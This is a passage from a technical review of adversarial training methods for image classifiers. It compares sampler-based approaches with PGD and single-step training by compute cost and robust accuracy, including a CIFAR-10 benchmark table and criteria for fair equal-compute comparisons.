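A trainer could also store each image's perturbation until the next epoch. At four bytes per value, this takes about 0.6 gigabytes for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and about 770 gigabytes for ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels. Random cropping and flipping also move the pixels between epochs, so a stored perturbation no longer lines up with its image unless the program transforms it the same way.

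DALE and PAT use one sample per image, which avoids running a full chain for each additional sample. This makes the gradient noisier, but averaging over a batch of 256 images and many epochs removes much of the noise. However, training loses the chance to correct several of the network's weaknesses around one image in the same update.

Keeping every position along a chain, by contrast, supplies many samples with almost no extra computation. In the experiment with 50 training images, Wang and colleagues fixed S × T at 100, so a chain produced 100 versions of an image with one step per version. PGD from 100 random starts with ten steps each would have required ten times as much computation. However, neighbouring versions in the chain are only one step apart, and a PGD run could also save its intermediate positions.

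Shortening the chains saves the most computation. Lengthening DALE's chains from 4 steps to 20 raised robust accuracy by less than one point and took about four times as much computation. However, short chains sacrifice convergence to the stated density, which is the main theoretical reason for using a sampler.

A faster model can also screen the proposals. Poppelaars and van Daalen describe a two-stage Metropolis–Hastings method in which a fast approximation of the target rejects bad proposals before the slower model evaluates them. A second acceptance test corrects for the approximation, so the chain still converges to the right density. In adversarial training, the faster model could be a small network, but it would have to stay accurate as the classifier changes at every update.

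### Tuning

HMC has more settings than PGD, and poor choices waste passes. Rice and colleagues note that the step size and the variance of the momentum need careful tuning. With too few leapfrog steps, the chain behaves like a random walk, and with too many, the path returns to regions it has already explored.

The final test of a setting is a complete training run. Trying every combination of three values for four settings takes 81 runs, which can require far more compute than the difference between the methods. Tuning by acceptance rate takes less compute. Poppelaars and van Daalen got their best results when they tuned differential evolution to accept 25% of its proposals, and a program can adjust the step size automatically to reach such a rate. It would have to keep adjusting during adversarial training, because the target density changes with the network. DALE and PAT have no acceptance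 test, so they cannot be tuned this way.

### Fast single-step training

The form of adversarial training that needs the least compute uses a single gradient step per update, for a total of two passes. Its weakness is catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy suddenly collapses. *SORA* (2026) reports that this is more common in single-step training than in other adversarial training.

Several remedies add random noise. FGSM-RS, a variant of the fast gradient sign method, starts the step from a random point in the perturbation set. N-FGSM draws its starting noise from a wider range, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) credits the stronger noise and the removal of clipping with preventing the collapse. Other methods penalise abrupt changes in the gradient or start from perturbations that worked earlier in training.

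Pan and Yao (*FastAT Benchmark*, 2026) trained networks with more than twenty such methods, using the same code and 100 epochs for each. The table shows some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations for AutoAttack. FGSM-PGI starts from earlier gradients, and NuAT penalises inconsistent predictions around each image. Weight averaging means testing a running average of the network's weights instead of the latest ones.

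| Training | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 69.17 | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 1,996 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.66 | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 1,941 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72 | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 2,647 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 2,937 |
| PGD | 85.35 | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 7,027 |

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. On CIFAR-10, this depends on whether PGD training uses weight averaging. NuAT beats PGD training without weight averaging by almost six points but trails PGD training with weight averaging by 0.4 points. NuAT takes only 42% as long, so it is clearly the better choice unless clean accuracy matters a great deal.

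Weight averaging adds 6.2 points to PGD training for 1% more time. That is more than DALE's lead over PGD training in its own experiments, so a study of samplers that omits weight averaging may report a gain that the baseline could have had with almost no extra training time.

These results also contain the best evidence that randomness helps training. N-FGSM gains 10.5 points over the plain one-step attack without taking longer. It adds noise and then takes one step along the gradient, much like a Langevin chain of length one, but its noise was not designed to match a target density. The noise seems to help by preventing the kind of attack failure that lets the network overfit.

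The benchmark also combined N-FGSM with Lin's remedy, which suppresses perturbations that no longer fool the network. The combination reached 47.38%, slightly below N-FGSM alone, so the remedy did not help further once the noise had stabilized training.

The single-step results make it harder to justify the compute that samplers use. A chain of ten gradient steps takes about as much compute as 10-step PGD, so to be worthwhile it has to produce a clearly more robust network than PGD training with weight averaging does. A sampler limited to the compute N-FGSM uses gets one step per update, which leaves almost no room for a chain.

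### Comparing methods at equal compute

A fair comparison fixes the total number of passes per training image but not how each method uses them. With 1,100 passes, 10-step PGD training can run for 100 epochs and single-step training for 550. PGD from two random starts can run for 52 epochs if training uses only the more damaging result. PAT with 100 steps could run for 11 epochs, and path sampling with 25 samples of two leapfrog steps for between 15 and 22. Some of these schedules are obviously poor, and a good experiment would use the single-step method to train a larger network instead of running it for 550 epochs.

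The count has to include burn-in, rejected proposals and every sample the method discards. Wall-clock time on the same hardware is a useful second check, because independent random starts can run in parallel while the steps of a chain cannot. Each method also needs the same number of tuning runs, a learning-rate schedule suited to its training length, and access to weight averaging and early stopping. The final test should include AutoAttack and several training runs per method.

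No published study of a sampler meets all of these conditions. The MNIST experiment of Rice and colleagues comes closest on the number of passes, because random draws, HMC and PGD all had 50 iterations per update. Even so, HMC may have used up to 50% more computation than the random draws once the weight gradients are counted. MNIST is also a small problem, and the experiment compared losses but did not include an AutoAttack test.

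DALE and TRADES used nearly equal computation on CIFAR-10, with ten steps each and very similar losses, but weighted the clean loss differently. PAT's results are harder to interpret, because its PGD baseline would need about 100 steps or several restarts per image to match PAT's computation.

CAT and Free took similar times on all three networks, and CAT's robust accuracy was 4.8 to 7.3 points higher. This is good evidence that CAT uses a small budget well, but it is not good evidence that sampling does, because CAT has no target density.

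Pan and Yao control the network, the schedule and the stopping rule, repeat every run, and report accuracy under AutoAttack and training time. They give each method the same number of epochs rather than the same amount of computation, so their accuracy comparison doesn't account for N-FGSM finishing in 28% of the time that PGD training with weight averaging takes. Their benchmark doesn't include a sampler, but the code is public, so a researcher could replace the inner loop of PGD training with a Langevin or HMC chain and change nothing else.
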